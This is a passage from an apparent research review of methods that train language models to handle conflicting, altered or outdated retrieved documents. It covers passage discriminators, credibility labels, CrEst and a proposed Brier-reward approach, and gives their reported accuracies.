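With 35% of the passages altered, this discriminator raised FiD's accuracy from 30.6% to 36.4%. With 25% altered, 96% of the passages it flagged had been altered, but it missed 35% of the altered ones. When GPT-3.5 was given only instructions and examples, 32% of the passages it flagged had been altered. Giving the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 24.2% to 28.6% when 35% of the passages were altered, still below the 36.8% it scored with no documents.

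The discriminator also helped on a second set of trivia questions, but the passages for those questions had the same kind of swap. It may have learned to detect names that don't fit their surroundings, which helps against crude tampering but not against a coherent false article. Hong and colleagues recognised that their swaps were unrealistic and released a harder collection, MacNoise, with contradictory passages written by GPT-4.

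In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use credibility labels that had been assigned separately. Each document in the prompt is labelled as having high, medium or low credibility. To make about 15,000 training examples, they labelled documents by how well they matched the question. GPT-3.5 was given the correct answer and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. In the tests, they also rated each document on its age and source, and used the lowest rating as its label.

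The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, when every prompt included labels. In the news test, 80% of the documents were outdated or irrelevant. In the other test, 75% were fake articles written by language models.

| Training | Outdated news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Same questions, without labels or explanations | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| With labels and explanations | 82.6% | 44.2% |

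Most of the gain on outdated news came from the labels and explanations, while most of the gain on fake news came from ordinary practice at answering questions. The fake articles all carried the lowest label, so a model that avoided low-labelled pages would never have followed one. The trained model was still right less than half the time. A version based on Mistral 7B reached 61.3%.

The result on outdated news is still encouraging, because the training labels reflected only relevance. The model had apparently learned to prefer documents with high labels, whatever the labels were based on. But this means the model is only as good as the labels, and Pan and colleagues leave assigning them to future work. A three-level label also can't represent how much two weaker sources should count against a better one.

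Later work has tried to supply the labels automatically. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates each document's credibility from how well it agrees with the others. It then adds the estimates to the prompt or uses them to adjust how much attention the model pays to each document. The estimates are less reliable when sources copy each other, because copies of a false report agree and so appear credible.

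### What each method teaches

| Method | What the model can learn | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Schuster and colleagues) | To answer consistently when a document repeats | Tables about invented entities |
| Brier reward (Igoe and colleagues) | Calibration, and which results predict the outcome in the fields it trained on | Structured summaries of real experiments |
| Discriminator (Hong and colleagues) | To recognise altered passages | Real passages with swapped names |
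| Credibility labels (Pan and colleagues) | To follow ratings that somebody else supplies | Real news pages, and model-written fake news |

None of these methods has taught a model which publishers are reliable. The outdated-news test comes closest to testing a model on conflicting natural documents, because it uses unaltered pages from a Google search. But some of those pages were irrelevant rather than conflicting, and the model was given credibility labels instead of having to judge credibility itself. The other tests use altered, invented or summarised material. The trained models are all small or medium-sized and date from 2025 or earlier, so it's unknown how much the strongest models of December 2026 would gain from the same training.

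The Brier reward seems the most promising basis for training this skill directly. A developer could collect real pages that disagree on questions with checked answers, keep the publishers' names and dates, and use the reward to score the probability the model gives each answer. The collection should include copies as well as independent reports, and the share of true claims should vary. Testing on publishers that never appeared in training would show whether the model had learned to judge sources or had only memorised which publishers to trust. The model would need evidence about an unfamiliar publisher, such as a record of its past accuracy in the prompt. Some small models ignored stated accuracy, which suggests that models also need training to use such a record.
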